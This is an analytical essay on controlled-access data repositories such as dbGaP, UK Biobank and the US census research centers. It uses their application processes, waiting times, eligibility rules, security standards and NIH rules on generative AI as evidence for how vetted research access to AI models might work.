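# Controlled-access data repositories as evidence about gated research access to AI models

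## What controlled access is and how it could inform AI policy

Controlled access, also called gated access, lets researchers use material that is too sensitive to publish. Researchers say who they are and what they plan to do, the holder vets them, and those who pass accept conditions on use. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, distinguishes controlled access from two looser arrangements. Under open access, anyone can download the data without credentials. Under registered access, users only have to sign up, and the repository may monitor what they do. Under controlled access, somebody reviews each request before the researcher sees any data.

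Public bodies and charities have run controlled-access data repositories for decades, so there is a record of how long researchers wait, who gets access and what they publish. Developers of AI models now face a similar choice between publishing a model, keeping it in-house and letting vetted outsiders work with it. Most of the relevant experience comes from two American repositories and a British one.

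### Three repositories

The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) is an archive of studies that relate people's genes (their genotype) to their traits and illnesses (their phenotype). It was built and is run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the National Library of Medicine at NIH. It opened in December 2006 with public summaries of two studies and began taking requests for individual-level records the following May (National Library of Medicine, 2007). Anyone can still read the summaries, but access to individual participants' records requires approval from a data access committee, which NIH (2026) describes as a body of federal employees with the appropriate expertise. The records are de-identified, meaning they carry no names or other direct identifiers. NCBI's *dbGaP Study Submission Guide* also requires submitters to cut dates down to the year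 or count them in days from a set point. Because the records still contain DNA and medical histories, an outsider who knows enough about a participant might work out which record is theirs, which is called re-identification. The formal basis for restricting access is consent. According to NCBI's *dbGaP Data Download*, the terms on which participants gave their data or samples determine whether the data can go into an unrestricted database.

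UK Biobank follows the health of 500,000 British volunteers, who were between 40 and 69 years old when they enrolled in 2006–2010. It is a charity whose core funders are the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust. It dates its beginning to 2003, and researchers first got access in April 2012. Its holdings include genome sequences, body scans, blood measurements, questionnaires and links to hospital, cancer and death records. Conroy, Sellors and colleagues (2019), in *The advantages of UK Biobank's open‐access strategy for health research*, call it "open-access", by which they mean that academics and companies from any country apply on the same terms. The term can mislead, because access is still controlled: applicants must be bona fide researchers with a health-related project in the public interest. Publishing the data would remove that limit and any control over who holds half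 a million medical histories. The danger of losing that control is real. In April 2026, de-identified participant data appeared on overseas commercial platforms, which led to a closure lasting months. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, treats the incident as a failure of oversight after approval.

The US Census Bureau holds microdata, the separate records of individual people and businesses from which statisticians build its published tables. The records come from surveys such as the Economic Census and from agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service. In 1982 the Bureau set up a Center for Economic Studies where outside academics could analyse them on site. Few researchers could travel to headquarters, so the Bureau later opened secure facilities around the country, now called Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, which Census staff operate with local universities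 and research institutions. The Bureau cannot publish the full records because Title 13 of the US Code makes it illegal for it to disclose information that identifies a person or a business. It does release anonymised samples, and it has developed synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real ones). Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero (2026), in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*, regard both as imperfect substitutes for the full records.

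### A copy, a platform or an enclave

Approved researchers can work under quite different conditions. In the simplest arrangement, which dbGaP has offered since 2007, they download the files and keep them on machines of their choosing. The holder then depends largely on a data use agreement, a contract that binds researchers and their institutions to stated uses and security duties. The 2007 dbGaP terms forbade researchers to pass the data to unauthorised people or to try to identify participants. The agreement gives the holder grounds to act against a breach, but the holder must first find out about it.

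A hosted platform keeps the data in a computing environment run by the holder or a contractor. Researchers log in from wherever they are and analyze the data on the platform. UK Biobank launched its cloud service, the Research Analysis Platform, in September 2021. Before that, it prepared data sets and delivered them to approved projects.

A secure enclave is a supervised facility, or a tightly closed computer system, from which nothing leaves without inspection. At the census centers, for example, researchers may take a table, a piece of code or a file out of the building only after an output check, in which officials examine it for anything that could expose a person or a firm.

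The difference between platforms and enclaves matters when users export data, although writers on data governance often group both as "trusted research environments". A platform without output checks may let an approved user export the records themselves, in which case it protects them little better than a download does.

### The Five Safes

Much of the field describes these arrangements with the Five Safes framework. It goes back to a proposal for a virtual research data centre that the board of the UK Office for National Statistics considered in 2003. The proposal had four headings, and the office had added a fifth, safe data, by 2008. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) sets out a question for each heading, and the three repositories provide examples.

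- Safe projects: is this an appropriate use of the data? UK Biobank accepts only health-related research in the public interest.
- Safe people: can the holder trust these users to follow the rules? Researchers at the census centers must pass a background check and swear to protect confidentiality.
- Safe settings: how much protection does the place of work give? At a census center the analysis happens inside a secure facility, under close monitoring.
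- Safe data: is the level of detail right for the purpose? Contributors to dbGaP strip out names, cities and exact dates before they submit a study.
- Safe outputs: could the results themselves expose someone? A census official may find that a table cell describes a single firm and refuse to let it out.

A system can be "safe" without scoring highly on every heading. Green and Ritchie treat the headings as scales that a holder can adjust, as long as the combination is acceptable. They illustrate this with three versions of one dataset. A file on the open internet has no controls on projects, people, settings or outputs, so thorough anonymisation has to provide all the protection. A licensed download has some control over users and loses less detail, though it might still lose most of its geography. In a secure facility, with human review of applications, compulsory training and manual checks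 on every output, the data need little more than the removal of direct identifiers. Strict controls therefore let researchers work with rich data, but they take up researchers' time and make the work less convenient.

The Five Safes framework can describe bad access controls as easily as good ones. Green and Ritchie mention a UK government organisation that declares itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they call meaningless. They also limit their account to research such as statistical analysis and exclude "AI modelling" because it raises different problems.

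### The question for AI policy

A current AI model consists largely of its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify them. Outside researchers can then examine the model's internals, retrain it and repeat one another's experiments without asking permission. People who want to misuse the model have the same access, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies.

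Structured access lets people use a model through a controlled channel without ever receiving the weights. The channel may only let users send text and read the reply, or it may let an approved researcher inspect the model's internal activity or fine-tune it (train it further on new examples) inside the developer's systems. Some structured access is open to any paying customer, but the comparison with data repositories concerns the vetted kind, where a researcher applies and the developer, or someone acting for it, decides whether to grant access.

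Controlled-access data repositories show what to measure when studying whether vetted access to a model can keep most of the scientific benefit of releasing it. Models differ from datasets in ways that could make the share of benefit kept higher or lower than it is for data.

Delay is the time from application to usable access. Conroy and colleagues report that the wait from submission to data release at UK Biobank fell from 69 weeks in 2013 to 24 weeks by the end of 2018. A 24-week wait may be tolerable for a cohort that scientists will study for decades, but for an AI model that is replaced within a year, it would use up much of the period when the research is most useful.

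Uptake is the share of researchers who use a resource, out of those who could. Deciding who could use it is difficult. Among 17,820 US-based authors of economics articles from 1991 to 2019, Nagaraj and colleagues identified 525, or about 3%, who had published with confidential census data. Many of the rest work on theory or on other countries and would have no use for US microdata, so the share among economists with a suitable question must be higher. We cannot calculate how much higher from these counts.

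UK Biobank reports over 22,000 researchers in more than 60 countries and more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers. These counts are hard to interpret because they don't show how many papers the same data would have produced without a gate.

Finally, controlled access excludes some people by rule or by inconvenience. dbGaP does not let graduate students or postdoctoral fellows submit requests, so they depend on a senior colleague to apply. One census center administrator told Nagaraj and colleagues that an hour's commute would stop a researcher from ever applying. Refusal statistics omit people who never apply, so a repository with a very high approval rate may still exclude many people.

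### Two baselines

Whether controlled access has worked well depends on the alternative. It can be compared with the research that would happen if the same data or model were freely available to everyone (the open baseline) or if only the holder had access (the closed baseline).

Suppose a hospital group owns a large collection of scans. Its own staff can produce 5 useful studies a year from them. If the group also gives approved outsiders access, the total rises to 40. If it put everything on the internet, the total would be 100. Controlled access therefore produces eight times as much research as keeping the scans closed, but 60 fewer studies a year than making them public. Both comparisons are correct, so advocates on either side can cite the one that supports their position.

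The policy question can be put as a fraction. Write *G* for research under the gate, *C* for the closed baseline and *O* for the open one. The share of the benefit of release that the gate preserves is

(*G* − *C*) / (*O* − *C*).

For the scans, this fraction is 35 / 95, or about 37%. Gated access would have to produce at least 53 studies a year to keep most of the benefit. A paper count such as UK Biobank's gives only *G*, and a claim that gated access "works" usually rests on *G* being well above *C*. Calculating the fraction also requires an estimate of *O*.

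The right baseline depends on what the holder would do without controlled access. Title 13 prohibits publishing the census records, so the realistic alternative to the data centers is no outside access, and the closed baseline is fair. The open baseline is fair for a developer that would otherwise have released its weights. If the developer would otherwise have kept the model private, even slow and burdensome controlled access may be an improvement.

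A data holder can seldom lawfully publish the same version of a dataset that it keeps behind the gate, because it would first have to remove so much detail. If the hospital group could publish only blurred scans without dates, and these supported 50 studies, the choice would be between 50 studies on poor data and 40 on good data, and counting studies would not show which was better.

### Why good papers do not prove that access helped

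Even comparing access with no access is difficult, because researchers choose whether to apply. Applying takes effort, and the people most likely to do it are able researchers with promising projects and a university that can help with the paperwork. The data holder's vetting may then select for the same qualities again. Such people would have written good papers anyway, so a raw count of papers overstates how much the data contributed.

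In Nagaraj and colleagues' sample, 14.6% of the articles that used confidential census data appeared in one of the five leading economics journals, compared with 7.65% of the others. Some of this gap would probably have existed without the confidential data, because 59% of the census articles had an author who had already published in one of those journals, compared with 38% of the rest.

One remedy is to compare papers by the same author, with and without the restricted data. This removes differences between people but not between projects, since an economist facing a long proposal and a background check will probably save the effort for the best idea. A second remedy uses the gradual opening of census centers across the country. When a center opens, nearby economists gain practical access at a date they did not individually choose, and a researcher can compare how their work changes with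 how the work of economists who still live too far away changes. Nagaraj and colleagues use this second design to argue that selection does not explain their results. It is the stronger of the two, provided that centers did not tend to open where research was already improving. It estimates the effect of making gated access practical, relative to the closed baseline. It does not estimate what economists would do with ungated access, because those near a new center still have to write the proposal and pass the background check.

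## Applying for access and waiting for approval

An application passes through at least two organisations, the applicant's own institution and the data holder, and the holder's decision can be a small part of the wait. Committees at dbGaP have usually decided within about two weeks, but researchers tend to report three or four months between filling in the first form and receiving the data.

Reviewers at each repository look for different things. A dbGaP committee compares the project with what participants agreed to. UK Biobank's staff judge whether the project concerns health and serves the public. The Census Bureau can admit only projects that benefit its own statistical programs, so its reviewers must also check for that benefit.

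### dbGaP: matching a project to participants' consent

An assistant professor who wants to search the records of a long-running heart study for genes linked to diabetes has the rank to apply. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* says applicants must be permanent employees at about the level of a professor or senior researcher, with staff or trainees under them. She also needs an account with eRA Commons, the system NIH uses to administer grants, and her university must register her there as a principal investigator, someone who leads research projects. A new account takes a day or two to reach dbGaP, according to NCBI's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*.

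She then chooses her data. dbGaP divides each study's participants into consent groups, and everyone in a group agreed to the same uses. In the heart study, some participants might have allowed any health research and others only research on heart disease. The diabetes researcher can request the first group's records, but her project does not fit the second group's terms. Nobody belongs to more than one group, so she will have data on fewer people than the study recruited.

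The application is short. She has 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words, to set out her aims, design and analysis plan and to explain why the project fits the consent terms. She adds a plain-language summary, lists her collaborators and names a senior IT official at the university who can vouch for its computer security. Some studies also require approval from the applicant's local ethics board, and universities handle this quite differently. Among 80 dbGaP users who answered a survey for *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014), 16% had gone through a full ethics board and 38% through an expedited review, while 35% said their institution had waived approval or did not require it.

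Next the application goes to the university's signing official, who has the legal authority to commit the institution to the data use agreement. The NIH committee receives the application only after the official has signed it.

Each dataset has a committee assigned to it. In *GAIN Data Access Experience*, Harris (2007) described an early one, which she chaired. It handled requests for data from the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN), a set of six studies that scanned the whole genome for variants linked to common diseases. The committee considered whether a request was complete, whether the proposed use respected the limits on the data, and whether the research might harm a group of people in some unforeseen way. It did not judge scientific merit, so even a brilliant study would fail if participants' consent did not cover it.

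A committee can approve a request, reject it or send it back for revision. Many of the common reasons NIH lists for rejection are clerical. Applicants name themselves as their own signing official, list colleagues at other universities as local collaborators, or give a Gmail address for the IT director. Others submit an ethics letter that does not meet the study's requirements, or describe a project that the consent terms rule out. Applicants can correct the application and resubmit it, so a rejection may delay the project by some weeks without ending it.

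Approval lasts one year. The researcher must then either renew it, with a report on progress, publications and any security incidents, or close the project and confirm that she has deleted the data. The signing official must approve either step. If the researcher misses the deadline, NIH may end all her current access and temporarily bar her and her collaborators from new requests. Haixu Tang of Indiana University, in comments that NIH (2017) collected from dbGaP users, called the first application "okay" but the yearly renewal "a bit painful". The burden grows with the number of datasets, because each approval has its own one-year term.

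NIH estimates that the application form takes a researcher 45 minutes and the signing official 30. These estimates come from simulations and exclude time spent thinking, chasing signatures and going through any ethics review. Applicants pay no fee. The system, including the part that handles incoming studies, costs the government about $7.5 million a year to run. It receives around 4,430 requests a year from 1,123 lead researchers, or about four each.

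### UK Biobank: health research in the public interest

UK Biobank's participants agreed to health-related research by both academics and companies, so its staff do not have to check each project against several sets of consent terms. They begin by reviewing the researcher, who registers for free using an institutional email address. UK Biobank aims to review the registration within 10 working days.

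The registered researcher then applies for a project. Under UK Biobank's *Completing your data access application form*, applicants name the condition they will study, describe the kinds of data they will use and explain how the findings could improve diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Someone developing a statistical method can qualify by explaining how it would improve health research. A separate answer covers the public interest, including the expected benefit to society and plans for publishing the results. Applicants also declare conflicts of interest and say whether their results might be contentious. UK Biobank publishes an outline of the project on its website, where participants can read how researchers use their records.

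UK Biobank staff pass each application to the charity's epidemiologists within 10 working days. Conroy and colleagues put the approval rate for proposals that request only data at 99%. Requests for blood, urine or saliva get a much stricter scientific review because the samples run out. Researchers can appeal a rejection within three months, but the appeals committee meets only quarterly.

After approval, the applicant must still pay a fee, which rises with the tier of data requested, and the institution must sign a material transfer agreement, UK Biobank's version of a data use agreement, before getting the data. Students pay £500 plus tax for data that supports their own research project, and UK Biobank has also subsidised groups from poorer countries. The agreement is not negotiable. Someone other than the lead researcher, with authority to bind the institution, must sign it. Every collaborating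 institution must sign too, so a project shared among four universities has to wait for the slowest of their legal offices.

Once the agreement is in force, the researcher has access for 36 months, compared with an initial 12 months at dbGaP, and can pay for an extension. Most projects also don't need a separate ethics review, because UK Biobank's general ethics approval covers them. Both arrangements move work from the applicant to the data holder, which can do it once for everyone.

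### The census centers: a benefit to the Bureau

An economist who wants confidential census records must make a harder case. Reviewers assess the proposal's merit, its feasibility, the risk that its results could expose a person or a firm, and the benefit to the Census Bureau. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, trace this last criterion to the law, which allows the Bureau to let outsiders use the records only to the extent that its own programs clearly benefit.

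Past users have supplied that benefit by improving the Bureau's data. One project led to a redesign of the Longitudinal Business Database, which follows American businesses over time, and another led to a new survey of management practices. An economist whose question matters to the public but would not improve the Bureau's statistics must find a way to benefit them or use another data source. Neither dbGaP nor UK Biobank sets a comparable condition, although UK Biobank requires researchers to return the variables they derive so that others can use them.

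After reviewing the project, the Census Bureau vets the researcher. Researchers who pass a background check and take an oath receive Special Sworn Status, which puts them under the same legal duties as Bureau employees, with the same penalties for breaking them. At dbGaP and UK Biobank, the main safeguard at this stage is a contract that the researcher's institution also signs. The census oath puts the individual at legal risk as well, so the Bureau has more reason to trust the people it admits, but researchers with other options have more reason to choose those instead.

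### How long applicants wait

Waiting times are better documented for the two health repositories than for the census centers, but the published figures range from three days to 69 weeks. They come from different repositories and years, and people measure the wait from different starting points to different end points.

Harris recorded when each researcher submitted a request, when the university signed it and when the GAIN committee decided. Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data*, followed the same committee through 2011 but counted only from the day it received a request. A July 2017 entry in NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) gives an average time for NIH's committees in general. The survey of dbGaP users times the whole process from the applicant's side. So do Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019), who describe in *Barriers to accessing public cancer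 genomic data* how their childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gathered data from dbGaP and other repositories.

| Source | What the clock covers | Period and sample | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris | Researcher's submission to university's signature | 2007, 24 requests | Median 3 days (range 0–17) |
| Harris | University's signature to committee's decision | 2007, 22 requests | Median 14 days (range 9–34) |
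| Harris | Researcher's submission to committee's decision | 2007, 22 requests | Median 20 days (range 9–38) |
| Ramos and colleagues | Committee's receipt to approval | 2007 and 2011, approved requests | Median 14 days, falling to 8 |
| NCBI | Committee review | 2017, sample not given | Average two weeks |
| *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* | Completing the application to receiving the data | 80 users, first application | Under 3 months for 37.5%, 3–4 months for another 37.5% |
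| Learned and colleagues | Application to approval, several repositories | To 2019, one team | Average 2–3 months, up to 6 |
| Learned and colleagues | Finding the data to having them ready for use | To 2019, one team | Average 5–6 months |
| Conroy and colleagues | Submission to data release, UK Biobank | 2013 and end of 2018 | 69 weeks, falling to 24 (type of average not given) |
| UK Biobank | Submission to data release | Later guidance, sample not given | Average 15 weeks |

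In Harris's figures, the wait was fairly short, and the committee accounted for most of it. But her figures cover only two dozen requests, all from the first months of a single committee, and a quarter of the requesters were GAIN investigators or their collaborators, who already knew the studies. The eight-day median for 2011 comes from a much larger operation, which had received 945 requests by then and approved 749 of them. That median covers only approved requests, so it leaves out how long rejected applicants waited.

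Applicants' total times are longer partly because they include the work before submission. At Santa Cruz, as at most research institutions, several offices, including the university's lawyers, had to approve an application, and disputed terms could go back and forth more than once. For the 30 survey respondents who had applied to dbGaP more than once, the latest application had taken about as long as the first.

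Combining datasets adds to the wait, because a researcher who needs several has to wait for the slowest committee. Suppose four committees work independently and each decides half of its requests within two weeks. The chance that all four answer within two weeks is one in sixteen. Every committee could therefore report a median wait of two weeks even though nearly everyone who applied to all four waited longer.

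When access is gated, other people's mistakes also take longer to find and correct. The Santa Cruz team needed RNA sequencing data, which show how active each gene is in a tumour. A paper's author pointed them to a dataset in the European Genome-phenome Archive, a controlled-access repository similar to dbGaP. They applied, waited a few months for permission, and discovered after the download that the dataset contained whole-genome sequences instead, a mistake they would have found the same day with open data. The RNA data were in another, mislabelled dataset, and the team had to apply again.

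Open release would have saved the team perhaps half of the five to six months it needed to get a dataset ready. The application took two to three months. Much of the rest went on downloading very large files, working out which sample each one came from and checking its quality. Over about two years, the team spent some 350 hours on samples that turned out to be too poor to use. Anyone who downloads the same files from an open website has to do that work too, so the application time is a better measure of the delay caused by gating than the full five to six months.

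#### What users told NIH

In the 2017 comments, Manish Gala, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, wrote that several committees handled requests in one to three business days, while applicants to the National Cancer Institute's committee had recently been waiting two months. He added that the committee's charter promised a review within 21 business days and that renewals were as slow as new applications. These waiting times are one experienced user's impressions, not measured averages.

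Another commenter, Russ Altman of Stanford University, called dbGaP a "write only" database because data went in but rarely came out, and said that requesting data had discouraged his students and postdocs. Heping Zhang of Yale University, who also commented, wanted a single body to review renewals that covered several datasets. People who answer a call for comments are more likely than most to have a complaint, so these remarks cannot show how common bad experiences were. In the survey, 32% of users agreed that requesting data from dbGaP was easy, and users' answers were associated with how long they had waited.

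More recent evidence is thinner and comes from statements in papers about how to obtain the data. *Integrating whole genome and transcriptome sequencing to characterize the genetic architecture of isoform variation* gives three to nine weeks for approval to use data from the Framingham Heart Study and two other cohorts, a process that includes a study proposal and an ethics review. *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss* says to expect an answer from the NIH committee within several weeks. These are estimates, not measurements, but they give no reason to think the typical dbGaP wait has fallen to days.

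UK Biobank's 15 weeks are easier to interpret because they cover everything from submission to data release, including payment and the contract. Registration comes first and can add another two weeks. Fifteen weeks is less than a quarter of the 2013 figure, but it is still most of a university term. A doctoral student with three years of funding would spend roughly a tenth of that time waiting.

### Who cannot apply

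Most exclusions happen before anyone reads the proposal. UK Biobank is more open to junior researchers than dbGaP is, because a student can lead an application if it also names a supervisor.

Independent researchers have trouble applying to both UK Biobank and dbGaP. UK Biobank requires an institutional email address and a second person who can sign for the institution. dbGaP requires a registered institution, a signing official and an IT director, each with an address at the organisation. A retired professor or a freelance analyst may have the skill to use the data but be unable to complete the application. Institutions can discipline their staff and are easier to hold to a contract, but requiring one selects applicants by employment, which is only an indirect sign of trustworthiness.

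In 2025 NIH barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories, as it recorded in a later notice (NIH, 2025). The US government's list covers China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as well as Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. The ban depends on where the institution is, so under that wording a Chinese geneticist employed in Boston can still apply, while an American employed in Shanghai cannot. Institutions in the listed countries could previously apply for dbGaP data, but now they cannot get access however good their research statement is.

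UK Biobank's standing guidance is that a researcher's location does not rule out access, but the charity stopped accepting applications in 2026 after the April leaks. The census centers require researchers to work on site, which makes access hard for economists who live abroad, whatever their nationality.

NIH changed its procedures as well as its eligibility rules. Since January 2025, applicants and their signing officials have had to attest that the data will be stored on systems that meet the agency's security standards. In December 2025, NIH published a draft policy for all its controlled-access data, not just the genomic data that earlier rules covered. It took comments until 18 March 2026 and published them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026). In response to the draft, FASEB (2026), a federation of American biology societies, complained that NIH's repositories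 still used several access systems. It suggested merging some of the repositories, which it expected to reduce paperwork and mistakes.

### Faster ways to decide

The savings from simpler administration have the longest record. When UK Biobank opened in 2012, applicants filled in two forms, each with its own payment and approval. Scientists, data analysts, the principal investigator and a committee of the board all took part in the review. Researchers had to justify the data fields they wanted, and staff prepared a separate dataset for each project. By 2018 UK Biobank had moved to a single form and let its scientists approve routine applications without the committee. It planned to drop the upfront payment and make it easier to request the core data as a whole.

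The wait for approval at UK Biobank fell by about two-thirds between 2013 and 2018. UK Biobank made several changes over those years, so the figures cannot show which one mattered most. It also relaxed its criteria for approval. Early applicants needed a well-defined question about particular causes and outcomes, while later ones could propose broad, exploratory work, so some of the gain in speed came from giving reviewers less to assess.

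The GAIN committee became faster, though its published record mentions no such change. Harris had listed working out the committee's role and review procedures among its early difficulties, so practice probably helped. Quicker approval did not lead to widespread abuse. Through 2011 the committee recorded eight breaches of the data-use conditions, most of them procedural, and none violated a participant's confidentiality.

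dbGaP itself is replacing its application software, and the old and new versions are to run side by side for six months. Collaborators at different universities used to file separate, identical requests, and the new system lets them sign a single one. It also offers a short renewal for projects that have not changed. NIH expects this to reduce the burden, yet its own estimates of the time per form are the same for both systems. Any saving would have to come from researchers filing fewer forms or making fewer mistakes.

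#### Approving the person once

A more radical design drops the review of each project. The data holder checks a researcher's identity and credentials, and the researcher can then use every dataset in that tier. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genetic data, has promoted a version called registered access. Supporters sometimes call the credential a researcher passport, because other data holders can accept it without repeating the checks. Mikael Linden of ELIXIR, a European network for life-science data, argued in GA4GH's *a new access tier for genomic and health related data* that an already verified researcher would not have to wait for access. NIH's All of Us program, which collects health data from American volunteers, lets registered researchers begin new projects on similar terms.

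Linden's point follows from the design, because researchers don't have to wait for a project review if there isn't one. Initial registration, training and any agreement that the researcher's institution has to sign still take time. Researchers who return often with new questions benefit most, while those who need one dataset once benefit least.

A passport can show that the diabetes researcher is a genuine scientist, but not that the heart study's participants agreed to research on diabetes. The design therefore suits data whose participants consented to broad use, but not the many older dbGaP studies with narrower terms, unless the data holder adds some other check on the project.

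UK Biobank looks like a natural candidate for dropping project review, since its participants gave broad consent and its reviewers approved 99% of data-only applications. But the high approval rate does not show that review achieves almost nothing, because researchers may never submit projects that would be refused if they know that someone will read the proposal and that the public can see the summary. UK Biobank could find out how often that happens by admitting a random sample of experienced users without project review and checking afterwards what they had done with the data.

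#### Letting software compare the terms

Automated review still checks the project, but faster. The data holder translates each consent form into standard codes, such as "any health research" or "heart disease only". The applicant describes the project in the same codes, and software compares the two. Within seconds, it would find that the diabetes project matches the first code but not the second.

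Committees have reason to want help from software. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* reports a survey of committee members in which 17% of committees received more than 100 requests a month, and 71% of members said their job description did not explicitly include the work. The committees also followed different rules. The full committee handled each request at 37% of them, while 11% left it to a single member. Decisions had to be unanimous at 41% of committees and needed only a majority at another 41%. Two committees with identical consent terms could therefore reach different decisions on the same project. Software would at least apply the terms consistently, if people had coded the consent forms correctly.

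Some of the committee's work cannot be expressed as codes. NIH's reviewers also ask whether a study might stigmatise a group and whether the applicant has made the purpose clear. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* cites work by Rahimzadeh and colleagues on automated "decision support", a more modest aim than automated decisions. Software could then approve the requests that clearly match and pass the doubtful ones to people.

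Automating the decision could save at most the time the committee takes. In Harris's data, an instant decision would have cut the typical wait from 20 days to about three, the time the university needed to sign. At Santa Cruz, it would have saved two weeks out of two or three months, if the committees took their usual time. Automation would help most where a committee is badly behind, as Gala said the cancer institute's was.

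#### One form for many holders

To reduce duplication, US statistical agencies now share one application for their restricted data, so an economist can use the same form to apply to the Census Bureau and other agencies. Similarly, some NIH repositories that hold other kinds of data now use dbGaP's request system to decide who gets access.

A shared application form saves typing and gives universities one set of questions to learn, but each data holder still makes its own decision. A researcher who requests data from three holders can receive three answers on different dates, and may not be able to start until the last one arrives. FASEB's proposed merger of repositories could do more than a shared form if it also led to one committee ruling on several datasets at once.

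## Where the analysis is done and what may leave

Once approved, the diabetes researcher can use the heart study's records, but she still needs a place to analyse them. Researchers can work on a downloaded copy, on a hosted platform or in a secure enclave. Where they work affects which tools they can use, what they pay and how easily others can check their results.

### dbGaP: a copy with conditions

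The researcher can download the files to her university's computers or work in a commercial cloud. Either way, NIH's current agreement limits her to the project in her application. If she finds a pattern relevant to a disease outside that project, she needs new approval before pursuing it. She needs only an amendment to add another dataset to the existing project.

She may share the files only with people NIH has approved. The same limit applies to derived data, such as imputed datasets, in which software has estimated genetic variants the laboratory did not measure. If anything leaks, she or her university must notify NIH within 24 hours and send a written report within three business days. If she moves to another university, she has to close the project, delete the data and apply again from her new post.

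When the project ends, she destroys her copies. Her university may keep an encrypted copy of the minimum needed to support the published results. She cannot use that copy to answer a new question, even one her original application covered, unless NIH approves another request.

### The security standard

On 25 January 2025, NIH replaced its older security guidance with a much stricter standard, NIST SP 800-171. The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote it for universities and companies that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), a guide from an association of university computing centers, lists 110 controls in the standard's second revision and 97 in the third. NIH accepts either revision. The controls include rules on who can log in, how the system encrypts data and how staff respond to a break-in. Users outside the United States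 who cannot meet the American standard may follow an international one, ISO/IEC 27001 (NIH, 2024).

The researcher must attest that every system she uses complies, including any cloud service. At the University of California, San Diego, the signing office cannot approve a researcher's request until her computing environment is ready, according to UCSD's *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*. Researchers with existing agreements could wait until renewal, but dbGaP approvals last a year, so the grace period ended in early 2026.

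CASC estimates that building a compliant system on site takes at least a year, but NIH announced the requirement only six months before it took effect. COGR, an association of research universities, asked whether NIH would consider giving universities more time. COGR's *Summary of Recent Significant Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) reports that NIH did not extend the deadline but agreed to accept systems with gaps if the university had assessed the gaps and written a plan to close them. The standard is therefore easier to meet than its list of controls suggests, and an attestation does not prove that every control is working, especially since NIH does not require an outside audit.

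Some universities have set tighter rules of their own. WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security* (2025) says researchers at Washington University in St. Louis must move NIH data off individual lab servers and into a certified facility when they renew. The university's Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud environments did not comply as of October 2025, so researchers could not use them for NIH data. Virginia Tech's *Accessing NIH Controlled-Access Datasets* bars personal laptops. UCSF's *Cybersecurity Update for Approved Users of NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* tells researchers at the University of California, San Francisco to keep even derived datasets of summary results inside approved systems. That is a broad reading of the rule on derived data, since NIH's own examples are imputed datasets and individual genetic variants.

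#### What compliance costs

Applying to dbGaP is free, but protecting the data is expensive. The University of Miami's *NIST Cybersecurity Framework* advises researchers with dbGaP-level data to budget $100,000 for the first year in the university's secure enclave and $50,000 for each later year. Computing costs another $700 to $5,300 a year. A three-year project on the largest machine would cost about $216,000, of which $200,000 would be for security.

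CASC cites a survey in which larger institutions reported spending about $213,000 on IT, preparation and training, while those with less than $100 million in research spending reported about $20,000. These figures are for whole institutions and leave out new computing hardware. The lower figure may simply reflect how little of this work small universities do.

A university can save time by adapting a system it already has. More than half of CASC's members upgraded systems they had built for patient records under US health-privacy law. Renting cloud services is also quick, but high-performance computing costs three to eight times as much in the cloud as on site, according to studies CASC cites. Researchers can also work on shared platforms. *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), a University of Southern California guide for its researchers, lists two outside ones, AnVIL and BioData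 Catalyst. NIH still permits downloads, but the cost of protecting downloaded data gives universities a reason to move researchers onto shared platforms.

#### NIH's reasons and the universities' objections

NIH (2025) says it wants to keep Americans' health data from foreign adversaries, protect participants' privacy and make its repositories follow consistent rules. The University of Southern California counts 43 repositories under the new requirements. According to the guidebook that NIH (2025) issued with the requirements, a repository that could not meet the security rules by 25 February 2026 had to switch off access until it could, or move its data to one that did. A repository may also propose lifting controls on some data, but NIH will not consider that for human genomes.

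Computing centers object that some controls do not suit hospitals, such as the requirement that staff escort visitors within the protected area. CASC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and Proposed Revisions to NIH Genomic Data* (2026) argues that a clinic that mixes research with patient care cannot do this without disrupting treatment. AMIA (2026), an association for medical informatics, asked NIH to avoid prescriptive standards that burden institutions with few resources. Its concern is plausible because much of the cost of a secure system is fixed, and a college with one dbGaP project cannot spread that cost across many projects as a university with fifty can.

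At Miami, security costs far more than computing. Of the two, only security is a cost of gating, because anyone who downloads an openly published dataset also needs a computer to analyse it.

### AI tools and models trained on dbGaP data

The diabetes researcher might want to ask a chatbot to look for patterns in the records, or to train her own model. NIH set rules for both in March 2025 in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*.

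She may not paste the data into a public AI tool, because that would pass them to a company outside her approved request. She may train a generative model on them if NIH has approved that use, but NIH treats the finished model, including its parameters, as derived data. She can share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and she must delete it when the project closes. She can keep using it by renewing the project.

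NIH is concerned that a model may memorise its training data and leak them later. For example, a model trained to produce realistic genomes might reproduce part of a participant's sequence. Anyone with a copy of the model could query it repeatedly without NIH knowing.

In a later request for comments, NIH called the restrictions a temporary pause and acknowledged that researchers had developed techniques to reduce the risk. It promised further guidance, but the 2025 rules still appear to be in force. They concern generative models and do not settle how NIH would treat a simpler model, such as a classifier that predicts diabetes.

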